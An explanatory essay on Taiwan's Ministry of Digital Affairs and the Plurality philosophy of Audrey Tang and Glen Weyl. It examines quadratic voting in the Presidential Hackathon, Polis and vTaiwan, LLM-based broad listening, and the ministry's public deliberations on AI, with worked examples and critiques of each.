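# Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and the Plurality Philosophy of Audrey Tang and Glen Weyl

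## What is Plurality, and how did it enter Taiwan's digital ministry?

Plurality is a political philosophy of technology developed by Audrey Tang, a programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister, and E. Glen Weyl, an American economist at Microsoft Research. They published a book about it, *Plurality*, in 2024 with a community of volunteers. Its chapter *What is ⿻?* defines the term as "technology for collaboration across social difference". The symbol ⿻, two overlapping squares, stands for the idea throughout the book. Tang could also act on the idea in government, because she led Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, or moda, from its opening in August 2022 until 20 May 2024.

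Tang came to government from civic hacking. Tang's official ministry biography, *唐鳳 部長*, mentions early work on the programming languages Perl and Haskell, and then the volunteer community g0v ("gov zero"), whose members build tools for civil society and call on people to "fork the government". Forking a program means copying it and developing the copy independently. g0v did this with official websites, and ministries sometimes merged the improved versions back into their own. Tang joined the cabinet in 2016 as a minister without portfolio, with a small office called the Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS), and had years of government experience by the time moda opened.

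### From Radical Markets to pluralism

Weyl came to Plurality from work on markets. In *Radical Markets* (2018), he and Eric Posner, a law professor, proposed new rules for property, voting, migration and data. Under one of them, owners would name a price for their property, pay tax on that price, and have to sell to anyone who offered it. Under another, quadratic voting, people would use a budget of credits to vote on the issues they care about most, and each extra vote on an issue would take more credits than the one before.

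He soon faulted *Radical Markets* for assuming "an atomized individual identity" (Weyl, 2019, *Radical Exchange 2.0*), and a year later he explained the mistake in economists' terms. The book's designs assume quasi-linear utility, which means that each participant cares only about how much money she has and the outcome of the decision at hand. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl (2020) gave the example of an auction for a work of art. The bidders are two colleagues in a New York office, a city gallery to which both donate, and the government of a developing country that wants the work back. Either colleague is nearly as happy if the other wins, because the piece will hang in their shared office. Both would much rather see the gallery win, and win cheaply, than the foreign government. The auction is therefore closer to three bidders against one than to a contest among four equal bidders.

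Quadratic voting has the same weakness, because it gives extra weight to support from many separate people but does not distinguish three strangers from three members of a clique. The criticism is especially damaging because *Radical Markets* was about goods that people create together. Where such goods are common, people have a stake in one another's wealth and the assumption fails, so Weyl concluded that the book "essentially assumes itself away".

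The replacement took shape over the next two years. In *A Crossroads, Not an Island*, Hitzig and Weyl (2020) answered a critic who thought *Radical Markets* neglected autonomy by saying that a flourishing individual is a crossroads of different communities. Weyl stated the new position in February 2022 in *Why I Am a Pluralist* (Weyl, 2022), defining pluralism as a social philosophy that recognises a diversity of social groups and fosters both their flourishing and their cooperation. Its institutional claim is that groups matter in themselves and no single group, including the nation, stands above the rest. Its epistemic claim is that no single expert method can work out the best order for society.

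He added three conditions: the set of groups must be free to change, groups must answer to their members, and they should aim to cooperate. He added these because fascist governments also claimed to represent society through its groups, and the statistician Corrado Gini designed a chamber of industries to replace Mussolini's parliament.

### The argument of the book

Tang and Weyl begin with the "narrow corridor", the idea from economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that free societies exist between social collapse and authoritarian rule. In Plurality's *A Widening Gulf*, they argue that information technology is narrowing the corridor from both sides. They describe social media, cryptocurrencies and some financial technology as "anti-social" threats, which weaken social ties and move markets out of the reach of law. Machine learning and networked sensors are "centralizing" threats,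 which make surveillance easier and let small groups of engineers set rules for billions of people.

Tang and Weyl attribute each threat to an ideology, using names from the computer game *Civilization VI*. Supporters of Technocracy expect AI to make goods abundant, and want to distribute the proceeds through something like a universal basic income and tightly control who may use the most dangerous systems. Tang and Weyl's leading example is Sam Altman of OpenAI, alongside China's national AI plan. Supporters of Libertarianism expect cryptography and markets to replace politics, and Tang and Weyl present the investor Peter Thiel as its leading figure. The game's third option is Digital Democracy, which they develop as Plurality. They also criticize existing democracies. Voting rules have barely changed in a century, public spending on research has fallen as a share of the economy in most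 of them, and Altman and Elon Musk report that they sought government money for OpenAI before turning to private investors.

They argue that none of this is inevitable, because societies choose their technologies by investing in them. The personal computer, which made people more capable, emerged in the same decade in which people expected an AI revolution.

This opening is the least well-supported part of the book. Plurality openly accepts grievances on both sides "even when they are imperfectly supported by the available evidence", and concedes that researchers still dispute how far social media causes polarisation. It also blames the two ideologies for weak productivity growth over the past half-century, during which American firms automated more work than they created. The economists it cites document this automation well, but it is much harder to believe that a philosophy about superintelligent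 machines led firms to automate, since they have plenty of ordinary commercial motives to do so.

The philosophical argument does not depend on that history. Its main claim is that Technocracy and Libertarianism both see society as made up of individuals and a whole, and disagree only about how much authority to give the individuals and how much to give the whole. *Plurality* calls this view "monist atomism" and says it leaves out most of social life, which consists of the many overlapping groups to which each person belongs.

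As an alternative, Plurality's *Connected Society* draws on Georg Simmel, a German sociologist of the early twentieth century. In its account of Simmel, people in a small village spend their lives in one circle of kin and take most of their identity from it. In a city, a person works with one circle, worships with another and campaigns with a third. The more circles a person belongs to, the less likely it is that anyone else belongs to exactly the same set. Group life therefore produces individuality, because people become distinct when their loyalties are divided. Simmel argues that the supposedly indivisible individual is really "dividual".

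If that is right, three basic institutions of modern states rest on a poor model. Private property assigns a thing to one owner. The nineteenth-century reformer Henry George objected that land gets its value from the people who settle around it. Tang and Weyl apply the same argument to the San Francisco Bay Area, where homeowners, cities, two universities, the state of California and the federal government could all claim some of the credit. Official identity ties a person to the state, although schools, doctors and friends also know things about her. One-person-one-vote counts individuals and ignores how they are connected. *Plurality* acknowledges that these institutions were simple, that strangers could use them, and that no welfare state could have paid pensions without a flat list of who was entitled to what. Any richer design has to match those strengths, and the book is more persuasive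 about what the simple rules leave out than about the drawbacks of richer ones.

In his 2022 essay, Weyl had given a statistical reason why relations between people should affect how their votes count. If votes are evidence about what is true or wise, agreement between political tribes is informative, but the tenth member of one tribe to agree adds little to the first nine, because people in the same tribe tend to make the same mistakes. A second argument concerns power and comes from a 1946 analysis by Lionel Penrose. If N people vote independently and at random, most of their votes cancel, and the typical margin is only about the square root of N. Ten thousand independent voters therefore swing a result by about 100 votes, while a disciplined bloc of the same size swings it by 10,000. Giving blocs votes in proportion to their headcount gives them far more than proportional power, and the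 remedy is to let their votes grow more slowly than their numbers.

Both arguments hold under their assumptions, but real voters are neither independent nor perfectly coordinated, and Weyl acknowledges that the right correction would be much more complicated than a square root. He draws from them the principle that a view with support across different groups deserves more weight than one with the same number of supporters in a single group. This principle links Simmel's sociology to the software that Plurality recommends.

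Tang and Weyl tried to write the book in the same spirit. They worked publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where readers could report problems or submit new passages for the community to consider. Plurality's *Finding Your Dao* promises contributors credit and a share in governing the project. The text has no copyright, and in *Plurality* Weyl and Tang report volunteer translations into more than a dozen languages.

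### RadicalxChange and Taiwan

Tang and Weyl were connected through the RadicalxChange Foundation well before their book. Weyl founded it to develop and spread the ideas that came out of *Radical Markets*, according to Microsoft's *E. Glen Weyl*. Tang announced that she was joining its board, with Weyl and the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, "to explore the political dimension of decentralism". In a 2022 essay on RadicalxChange's site, Weyl names Tang among his fellow board members and credits them with changing his mind. She kept her seat while heading moda, according to InfluenceWatch, which drew on the foundation's website in August 2023.

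Taiwan adopted mechanisms from the foundation's circle. The clearest case is the Presidential Hackathon, a yearly government competition for public-service projects. *Projects that use Plurality in Note part 4 by mashbean brief* reports that the competition used quadratic voting to judge entries. Tang described the board's work as trying out new mechanisms in cryptocurrency communities and then applying them in places such as Colorado. She compared this to the relationship between vTaiwan, a volunteer platform for debating regulations, and Join, the government's own participation site.

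Taiwan, in turn, gave Weyl and RadicalxChange an example to point to. Weyl ended his 2020 self-criticism with the hope that Taiwan, which had used the ideas "in the most thoughtful ways", would show others how. His 2022 essay closes with Tang's job description, a short poem in which Tang answers the slogan "the singularity is near" with "the plurality is here". RadicalxChange now presents Taiwan as its first national success and credits the book with inspiring Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven parliamentary seats in 2026. This is the foundation's account of its own influence, and the same few people design the mechanisms, adopt them and report that they work.

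### Plurality inside moda

The Diplomat's *Hopes and Concerns for Taiwan's New Ministry of Digital Affairs* (2022) found no concrete policy framework when the ministry was founded. It interpreted the choice of Tang as the main sign that Taiwan would take a different path from South Korea and Japan. South Korea hoped for economic recovery, while Japan's new agency was mainly repairing the gaps that COVID-19 had exposed in government computing.

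In a December 2023 talk at the London School of Economics, which Thian's *Turning conflicts into co-creation* reported for the magazine GovInsider, Tang said that moda joined three tasks most governments keep apart: democratic participation, progress (the digital industries) and safety (cybersecurity). In *Speech at LSE IDEAS*, Tang argued that a ministry responsible for all three need not trade one for another. Her example was the pandemic, when demands for privacy conflicted with public health and engineers responded with cryptography that can prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. The example explains why Tang wanted the people responsible for each task in one ministry, but some conflicts between safety and progress will have no technical solution.

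The philosophy also gave the ministry part of its vocabulary. In Taiwan, 數位 means "digital", but before a word for people it means "several", so Tang could point out that 數位部長, "digital minister", literally reads as "several ministers". Tang began calling herself the "plural minister".

Tang described the job of moda's Department of Plural Innovation as working with civil society on data and AI systems that protect privacy and bring people of different ideologies closer. She gave community notes, the reader-written corrections on social media, as an example. (By September 2026 the ministry's *News and Releases* carried items from a Department of Data Innovation.) There was also a Plurality Section, which was responsible for interoperability between online platforms and virtual worlds. Telephone customers can call people on any network and keep their numbers when they change companies, whereas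 a social media account works only on its own platform. The section was meant to help remove such barriers, and mashbean lists two planned projects, one on digital identity without a central issuer and one on certificates for social impact.

This aim is worthwhile but much narrower than the book's. Being able to move an account does not bring hostile groups together, although it may keep one company from controlling the place where they meet. The names on moda's doors are evidence of what Tang hoped for, but not of what the ministry did. Tang told the London audience that, inside the ministry, any of the roughly 600 staff could start a petition under a pseudonym, and that she used a monthly live stream to answer petitions that had 100 votes. She put the limit of what one facilitator can hold in mind at 600 people, and she wanted opinion-mapping software for larger groups.

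Taiwan's experience and the theory of Plurality influenced each other, and the dates show that the book did not simply inspire the ministry. Tang was using "Plurality" for a technological agenda from 2016, Weyl's essay came out six months before moda opened, and nishio, in *What is Plurality*, dates the pair's joint proposal to September 2022, a month after the opening. Tang was still co-writing the book at the time of the London talk. Much of its material is Taiwanese, and HackMD's *Description and Summaries*, a draft of its publicity, introduces the writers as "the architects of Taiwan's internationally acclaimed digital democracy". Taiwan is therefore awkward to cite as proof, since a theory drawn partly from its experience will naturally fit it. Applying the theory in places its authors did not have in mind would be a harder test.

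### Criticism and replies

Vitalik Buterin reviewed the book at length in August 2024. He invented a funding mechanism with Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, contributed a passage on the three-body problem to the book, and supplied one of the endorsements in Plurality's *Endorsements*, so his objections deserve more weight than his praise. His praise is still considerable. Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, admires the attempt to unite people around principles when most successful movements unite around a task or a leader, and describes it as an attempt to reinvent liberalism.

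Buterin's first complaint is that the word "Plurality" covers too much. It includes both the claim that healthy connections between people matter and the claim that voting rules should measure how connected people are, and a reader could accept either and reject the other. He partly attributes this to the number of authors, and adds that nineteenth-century liberalism also combined different ideas. moda also uses the word for portable accounts, which suggests that he has a point.

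Weyl anticipated a version of this in 2022, when he asked whether Plurality was "underspecified" and whether its flexibility would let technically skilled elites pass off their own interests as neutral rules. He answered that a few designs will probably work well under many different assumptions, which would leave less room for manipulation. He presented this as cautious optimism, and the essay lists the issue among the open research questions.

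A more technical but central objection is that if votes from unconnected people count for more, somebody has to determine who is unconnected, and groups will have every reason to hide their ties. Buterin notes that political operators have faked independent support for centuries, and that people would just post differently if a system read their social media posts for signs of connection. He would infer the ties from the votes themselves, so that two people who agree on everything else count for less when they agree again. He acknowledges that this is imperfect, because in the funding version the amount an attacker can take grows with the square of the number of accounts he controls.

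Weyl replied, also in 2022, that strong ties are valuable in themselves. He argued that in a society that rewards standing within communities, people would lose by concealing their membership, much as few white men try to pass as black women to benefit from affirmative action. This argument works for groups with status to protect, but less well for fake accounts, which have no standing to lose, or for persecuted minorities, who Weyl agrees sometimes hide.

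Buterin also finds that the book has no notion of better and worse ideas, only of gains from combining more perspectives. This is a real disagreement between the two sides. Weyl knew that the statistical case for voting also favours giving better-informed people more weight, but he chose not to build on it. He reasoned that people can broadly agree about which groups think alike, but hardly at all about whose judgement is better. Buterin would add prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, and let a record of correct predictions decide whose judgement is better. These markets seem a useful supplement for questions of fact, but they don't help much with disputes over values, which include many of the disputes that interest Tang and Weyl.

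The hardest objection to answer is that Plurality can be used to justify opposite positions. It favours whatever is least like the dominant forces in society, so Buterin asks whether billionaires are then a welcome counterweight to like-minded governments, or governments a welcome counterweight to like-minded billionaires. He suspects people will pick the answer they already liked. Weyl's hope for robust designs does not settle this, since someone must choose which divisions a voting formula measures before it can balance them. Buterin concludes that Plurality is best as a complement to existing political frameworks. He also finds Tang and Weyl's technological ambitions tame. They speak of 10% more economic output and two extra decades of life, and he wants a future thousands of times better, though he thinks their ideas about shared ownership could help spread the gains of very fast growth.

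Weyl raised the remaining doubts himself. One is that such experiments are risky. He answered that they can start small, in cities, online communities and places like Taiwan, and Tang later described moda in similar terms, as a "sandbox" within the government. Another is that the calculations would need a complete map of everyone's relationships, but he answered that many can run without a central authority. He took a third doubt, about legitimacy, most seriously, because voters may not accept a result they cannot work out for themselves. He answered that the American constitution must also have looked opaque at first, and that designers may have to settle for a less efficient rule that people understand.

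## How do the methods that Plurality recommends work?

The methods that Tang and Weyl recommend differ widely in how much they reward support across groups. Quadratic voting in its ordinary form measures how much each person cares but does not account for how voters are connected. Polis, an online consultation program, groups people by how they vote and searches for statements that every group accepts. Broad listening uses language models to sort large numbers of written comments by topic, and involves no voting.

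### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, n votes for one option cost n² credits from a voter's budget, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The second vote therefore adds 3 credits, the third adds 5, and the nth adds 2n − 1. A voter who would give up 10 credits for one more vote for her favourite stops at five votes, because the sixth would cost 11. A voter who would give up 20 stops at ten. The cost is squared so that a voter who cares twice as much casts twice as many votes. If every vote cost one credit, both voters would spend everything on their favourite.

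Taiwan's best-known use of the method is the Presidential Hackathon, which is open to civil servants and the public. The contest began in 2018 and adopted quadratic voting the next year, according to Tang and Peng's *“Quadratic Voting” and “Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax”* (2019). The cabinet organised the 2026 contest under the guidance of the Presidential Office, with moda as co-organiser, and the Ministry of Agriculture ran it, according to the contest rules, *2026 總統盃黑客松 活動須知* (Presidential Hackathon, 2026). People voted from 1 to 10 September, after confirming an email address and a phone number on the government's Join site.

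Each voter gets 99 credits, according to the 2026 voting manual, which lists moda among the organisers. The budget was the same in the 2021 voting guide. A voter who casts nine votes for one project spends 81 credits and has 18 left. She can spend 16 of those on four votes for another project and the last two on one vote each for two more, for a total of 15 votes across four projects. With 100 credits she could spend everything on ten votes for a single project, but with 99 she always has some left for others.

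Tang has said that people on average vote for at least four projects, perhaps six or seven, and that the resulting top 20 makes "everyone feel they have won a little bit". In 2024, 7,267 people voted, according to the Presidential Hackathon's *2024 總統盃黑客松提案「民眾票選」統計結果* (2024), compared with 9,536 in the official 2020 results. Some voters in 2024 concentrated their votes on one entry. An entry whose title roughly means "rushing medicine in" received 3,477 votes from 437 people, or about eight each out of a possible nine, so its supporters used on average at least 63 of their 99 credits on it. A disaster-response entry received 2,178 votes from 273 people, also about eight each. Supporters of an entry on medical records averaged fewer than three.

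These numbers show a limit of the method when the credits are free, though they do not prove that anybody cheated. Credits have no use outside the vote, so someone who logs in to support one team has no reason to save any. She will cast nine votes whether she cares deeply about the project or is doing a friend a favour.

The organisers give the public vote little weight. The Presidential Hackathon's *2024 總統盃黑客松_初審入選前 20 強團隊* (2024), the shortlist of 20 from 151 proposals, omits the disaster-response entry but includes a project for young farmers that received 397 votes. Under the 2026 rules, the public vote counts for 12% of the first-round score (30% of a "social impact" mark worth 40%). Judges alone choose the five winners. The hackathon is therefore weak evidence that quadratic voting picks better projects, though it does show that thousands of people can use the method.

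The main weakness of quadratic voting is that the same number of credits yields more votes when it is split among more people. One person with 81 credits can cast nine votes for a project, while nine people with 9 credits each can cast three votes apiece, or 27 in total. In the hackathon everyone gets 99 credits, so a person could exploit this weakness by opening extra accounts, each with another 99 credits. The email and phone checks make this harder.

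They don't stop real people from making deals. Suppose Ann cares only about a flood-warning project and Ben only about a school-bus app. Voting separately, each casts nine votes for their own project. If they agree to help each other, each can use 98 credits to cast seven votes for each project, giving both projects 14 votes.

The proposed fix is to discount votes from people who are closely connected. Buterin would give each pair of voters one vote, divided among the issues on which the two agree. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie vote "yes" on an issue, and David and Eve vote "no". Normally "yes" would win 3–2. But Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, so each of their pairs divides its vote among several issues, and together the pairs contribute only 11/12 of a vote to this one. David and Eve agree only on this issue, so their pair contributes a full vote and "no" wins.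 The calculation is clever, but the result would be hard to explain to the majority who lost.

Weyl's version starts from a list of groups instead. He and two colleagues proposed it for quadratic funding, a method related to quadratic voting, where a sponsor adds money to people's donations. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) summarises the proposal. In the original quadratic funding formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. Nine donations of $1 produce $81, while one donation of $9 produces $9.

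In *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Miller, Weyl and Kanich prove that this formula overspends when donors also care about how much the project benefits one another. Their replacement compares groups in pairs. For each pair, it totals each group's donations, leaving out people who belong to both, then multiplies the two totals and takes the square root. Totals of $50 and $50 add 50 to the project's score, while totals of $100 and $0 add nothing.

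Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, introduced the replacement in late 2023. Of its next 38 funding rounds, 32 used the new formula or blended it with the old one, and they gave away about $4 million. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds, and all eight thought the new formula distributed money better. Half worried that people now had less reason to take part, since a popular project could no longer multiply its funding just by advertising. One described a more basic problem, which was that Gitcoin had little information about its donors and so treated people who gave to the same project as a group. Donors who had independently noticed that the same teams did good work therefore lost influence.

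That last problem would matter at least as much in an election, where people may agree because they are right. The evidence is also about donations, and it comes from the formula's designers and a small group of users. A volunteer group called the Plurality Network has built a voting version, which adjusts quadratic votes for people's workplaces and their favourite ideology from *Civilization VI*. The hackathon's 2026 manual describes only the ordinary rule, so Taiwan's main use of quadratic voting still doesn't account for the connections between voters that Tang and Weyl care about most.

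### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis identifies groups from the votes, as Buterin's method does, but it doesn't choose a winner. A convener asks an open question, and participants answer with short statements. Other participants see the statements one at a time and agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which makes trolling harder. Participants who dislike a statement can write another for others to vote on.

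Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company that developed the program Polis, describe its calculations in *Polis* (2021). The program arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most participants see only some of the statements, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

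The software then turns this table into a map. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the two combinations of statements on which participants differ most, and gives each person a position on both. People who vote alike end up close together. A clustering program then divides the participants into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes people most similar within groups and most different between them. These steps use only the votes, not the wording of the statements, so the software worked in Chinese without any changes.

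Polis can then calculate what its developers call group-informed consensus. For each group, it adds one to the number of people who agreed with a statement, adds two to the number who voted on it, and divides the first total by the second. These additions keep the result close to one half when very few people in the group have voted. Polis multiplies the results for all the groups to get the statement's score.

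Suppose a group of 300 people and a group of 100 all vote on two statements. The first statement has 270 supporters in the large group and 10 in the small one, so its score is 271/302 × 11/102, or about 0.10. The second has 195 supporters in the large group and 65 in the small one, so its score is 196/302 × 66/102, or about 0.42. The second statement ranks far higher, although it has 260 supporters in total and the first has 280.

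The formula protects minorities by letting any group, however small, lower a statement's score. The score therefore depends heavily on how Polis groups the participants. A statement with 65% support in every group scores about 0.42 if Polis finds two groups but only about 0.12 if it finds five, so comparing scores from different consultations makes little sense. The ranking also favours statements that nobody could object to, and a ministry still has to work out which of them are useful.

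*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that principal component analysis, which produces the map, was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that the usual way of forming clusters may not be the right one for supporting deliberation. Small and colleagues admit that their own treatment of missing votes is "somewhat ad hoc". These votes are not missing at random, because Polis chooses which statements to show people partly by how well they separate opinions. The groups usefully summarize how people voted, but another reasonable method could produce different ones.

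vTaiwan was the first large test of Polis in government. In 2014 the student-led Sunflower Movement occupied government buildings to stop a trade agreement with China. The government then invited activists to create a platform for communicating with young people, and g0v built vTaiwan in 2015, according to MIT Technology Review. Organisers chose and explained an issue, ran a Polis consultation, and then brought people together to discuss the results before officials drafted a law.

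The 2015 consultation on Uber is the standard example. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repeated statements, and the analysis covered the remaining 98 statements and 1,238 participants. Polis found one group in favour of Uber and one against. The groups disagreed about whether Uber drivers were safer and whether the company already faced enough regulation, but both supported liability insurance and fair rules. Nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport generally.

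The wording of the statements mattered a great deal. People who opposed Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi services could improve. A conventional survey might have asked only about manners and reported a deadlock. This is good evidence that letting people write the statements can reveal agreement, though Small and colleagues did not run a conventional survey for comparison.

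People choose whether to join a consultation, and Polis cannot correct for those who stay away. The organisers of the Uber consultation invited drivers' groups and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of different genders and in different places. vTaiwan's face-to-face meetings were looser about who attended, and Tang compared them to a dinner party where "whomever shows up are the right people", in a conversation recorded on archive.tw (2020).

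Letting participants select themselves is a poor way to learn what a country thinks, though it may be a good way to find volunteers. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that vTaiwan held a consultation on AI regulation in December 2024 in which 104 people voted online and 44 self-invited participants came to a workshop. Polis sorted the voters into five opinion groups, averaging about 21 people each.

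The government also had no duty to act. In *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (Horton, 2018), Beth Noveck, who directed the Governance Lab at New York University, criticizes such projects in general for this, though she considers vTaiwan "far more institutionalized" than others. She is more pessimistic in the later *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*. There she credits the platform with letting more than 200,000 people help to shape 26 pieces of national legislation, but quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create it, as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018 and that legislators "don't take it seriously".

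By 2025 volunteers were running vTaiwan without direct government support, according to a case study by the organisation People Powered, quoted in *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025). Polis, the software vTaiwan used, has done better. Small and colleagues report that Join adopted it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis consultations, reports that Dutch ministries and provinces have been developing their own version since 2023. vTaiwan declined mainly because officials could ignore its results, and a better consensus formula would not have changed that.

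### Broad listening

Polis asks people to vote on other people's statements, and many won't take the time. Broad listening works with whatever people write or say. The name reverses the idea of broadcasting, in which one person speaks to many. Hirokazu Nishio, a Japanese engineer who has documented the method, titled an article "The Technology that Makes Everyone a Shotoku Taishi", after a prince who, according to legend, could understand ten people talking at once.

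The process starts with comments collected from forms, social media, telephone calls or meetings. A language model usually breaks long comments into separate points. Another model turns each point into a vector, a list of numbers, so that points with similar meanings have similar vectors. A clustering program groups similar vectors, and a language model labels and summarizes each group. A well-designed report also links each summary to the original comments.

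For example, a city might receive the comments "the last bus leaves before my shift ends" and "run the trains after midnight". These share almost no words, but their vectors should be close, and the software might put both under "late-night transport". The summary could then be that residents want later services. A third comment, "later trains would wake up my whole street", is about the same topic and may well end up in the same group, although its writer opposes later trains. A poor summary would misrepresent her as a supporter or omit her view.

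Polis groups people by how they vote, while broad listening groups comments by what they are about. A large group of comments means that many people raised a subject or that a few raised it repeatedly, and it is weak evidence of how many others agree. An organised campaign can make its group larger by sending hundreds of slightly different comments.

Japan has adopted the method quickly. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, used it when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 at 33. He consulted Tang before the campaign, and she praised his combination of broad listening and open-source methods, according to Nishio's *Takahiro Yasuno to run for Governor of Tokyo* (the machine-translated title misreads Anno's surname). His team used Talk to the City, an open-source program that groups and summarises comments, and put its election materials on GitHub.

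In a transcript on archive.tw, Tang says that anyone could suggest changes to Anno's platform during the campaign, and that older voters could telephone a clone of his voice. His avatar also answered people on YouTube around the clock. She adds that his platform came first for usefulness in an independent ranking of all the candidates' platforms, ahead of the incumbent Yuriko Koike's. Koike won a third term, and Anno became an adviser to GovTech Tokyo, the body that supports the city's digital services.

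Tokyo's government soon used broad listening itself. In November 2024 it began collecting opinions for a long-term plan for the city in the 2050s, and GovTech Tokyo later explained the technical work publicly, according to *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*. Anno later founded the party Team Mirai. Tang has said that Japan's governing party and its two largest opposition parties all use the method. If so, it has spread much further in Japanese politics than quadratic voting has in Taiwan's.

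The method's popularity with politicians is not evidence that its summaries are accurate, since a party may like it because it produces a readable report in a few hours or because asking for comments is good publicity. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) considers what language models could add to consultations and what could go wrong. Models have since improved greatly and make fewer crude mistakes, but a fluent summary can still exaggerate how much people agree, and the choice of how many groups to form can hide an unusual view inside a common one.

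Links to the original comments let a reader check whether those comments support a summary, but they don't lead her to comments that the software dropped or filed under another heading. These are the most likely to come from people with unusual concerns. To find them, someone has to read a random sample of all the comments submitted and check how much of it appears in the report.

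## How did the ministry consult the public about AI, and what came of it?

moda consulted the public about AI in two rounds, with workshops in 2023 and an online deliberative poll in March 2024. Both belonged to the Alignment Assemblies, a series of public deliberations on how AI should behave and how governments should regulate it. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, runs the series with governments and AI companies. Divya Siddarth, a social scientist formerly at Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind, founded CIP in August 2022.

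### The 2023 workshops

Tang started the project with CIP at the Summit for Democracy in March 2023, and moda became an official partner on 25 May (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2023). OpenAI and Anthropic were also partners. The ministry wanted to find out what people in Taiwan needed from AI and what they feared, and to pass the results on to policymakers and developers.

The ministry first collected opinions online with Polis. A centre at National Chengchi University sorted them into six themes, including intellectual property, open data and how to recognise false information. People then discussed the themes in person in Taipei and Tainan, on dates the ministry gives as 26 August and 2 September. They asked whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves. Most groups wanted some way to trace AI-generated material to its source, and one session recommended that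 marking it be compulsory. Participants also wanted the government to hold regular public hearings.

Most of the workshop participants had volunteered after contributing to the ministry's Ideathon, a competition for ideas, and the rest were invited experts. Far more of them worked in design than in other fields. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, the organisers acknowledge that the participants were not typical of the public and recommend more varied recruitment. Yet they also call the participants' views "the legitimate foundation and primary reference for national governance", which is far too strong a claim for the views of volunteers and invited experts.

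In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, a transcript from April 2024, Tang says the workshops contributed to a "constitutional" document for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model built on Meta's Llama. This would be a rare case of a public consultation shaping a model's training. But the workshops' conclusions mostly concern hearings, education, labelling and help for industry, and many seem hard to turn into rules for a chatbot.

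### The deliberative poll of March 2024

moda's next assembly had a much stronger design. A deliberative poll surveys a recruited sample, gives people balanced information and time to discuss it with each other and with experts, and then surveys them again. The subject was "information integrity", which roughly means that people can rely on the accuracy of what they find online while still meeting a variety of views. moda commissioned the poll from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

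The ministry used 111, the government's official short number, to send 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers, and received 1,760 valid replies. The organisers selected participants from the respondents to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. They also recruited digital practitioners through companies and online networks. On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten, with 12 of the groups reserved for practitioners.

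Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, which the organisers had discussed with seven experts, and watched two short videos. Stanford's software ran the discussions, timing speakers, prompting quiet members to talk and displaying the agenda. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of experts.

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the event, and the organisers counted any score of 6 or more as support. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* gives the results for 17 proposals, including these:

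| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should bear primary responsibility for it | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that violate the standards | 83.5% | −6.9 |
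| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use on content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The organisers had asked people to discuss whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more, but the survey did not require respondents to choose between the two. If 85.3% gave primary responsibility to platforms and 86.2% gave it to the government, at least 71% must have given it to both. This shows that people wanted somebody to act, but a minister could not tell from it who should act first.

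Of the participants, 87.9% wanted the government's AI tests to include criteria for information integrity. Their average score for this rose only slightly, from 8.14 before the discussion to 8.19 after it, so the discussion mainly confirmed what people already thought.

The ministry's summary highlights the rise in support for detection technology, but support fell for 14 of the 17 proposals. Most had started at around 90%, so they had little room to rise. The ministry also observes that people became more cautious, which fits the figures better than growing agreement does. The share of participants who saw AI as having a positive effect on their daily lives rose by 9.3 points to 76.5%, but the share who saw a negative effect more than doubled, from 16.1% to 34.9%.

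The most striking result was that support for disclosing algorithms fell from about 83% to 55.6%, a net change of roughly 120 participants. An ordinary survey would have found overwhelming support for a policy that many people abandoned after an afternoon's discussion. The ministry does not explain the change. Perhaps participants heard that spammers could exploit a published algorithm, or that disclosure would expose trade secrets. It is hard to tell whether they had found a real flaw in the idea or one side had just argued more persuasively without knowing which arguments changed their minds.

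Trust in moda rose by 9.2 points to 68.2%, and trust in scholars and experts rose by 9.8 points to 71.2%. Participants also got about half a question more right on a knowledge quiz. They rated the handbook and the expert session 8 out of 10, and the group discussions 7.

### How representative were the participants?

The random text messages were an improvement on the workshops, but fewer than 1% of them got a valid reply. People who answer a government message about AI and then give up a Saturday afternoon are likely to be unusually interested in the subject.

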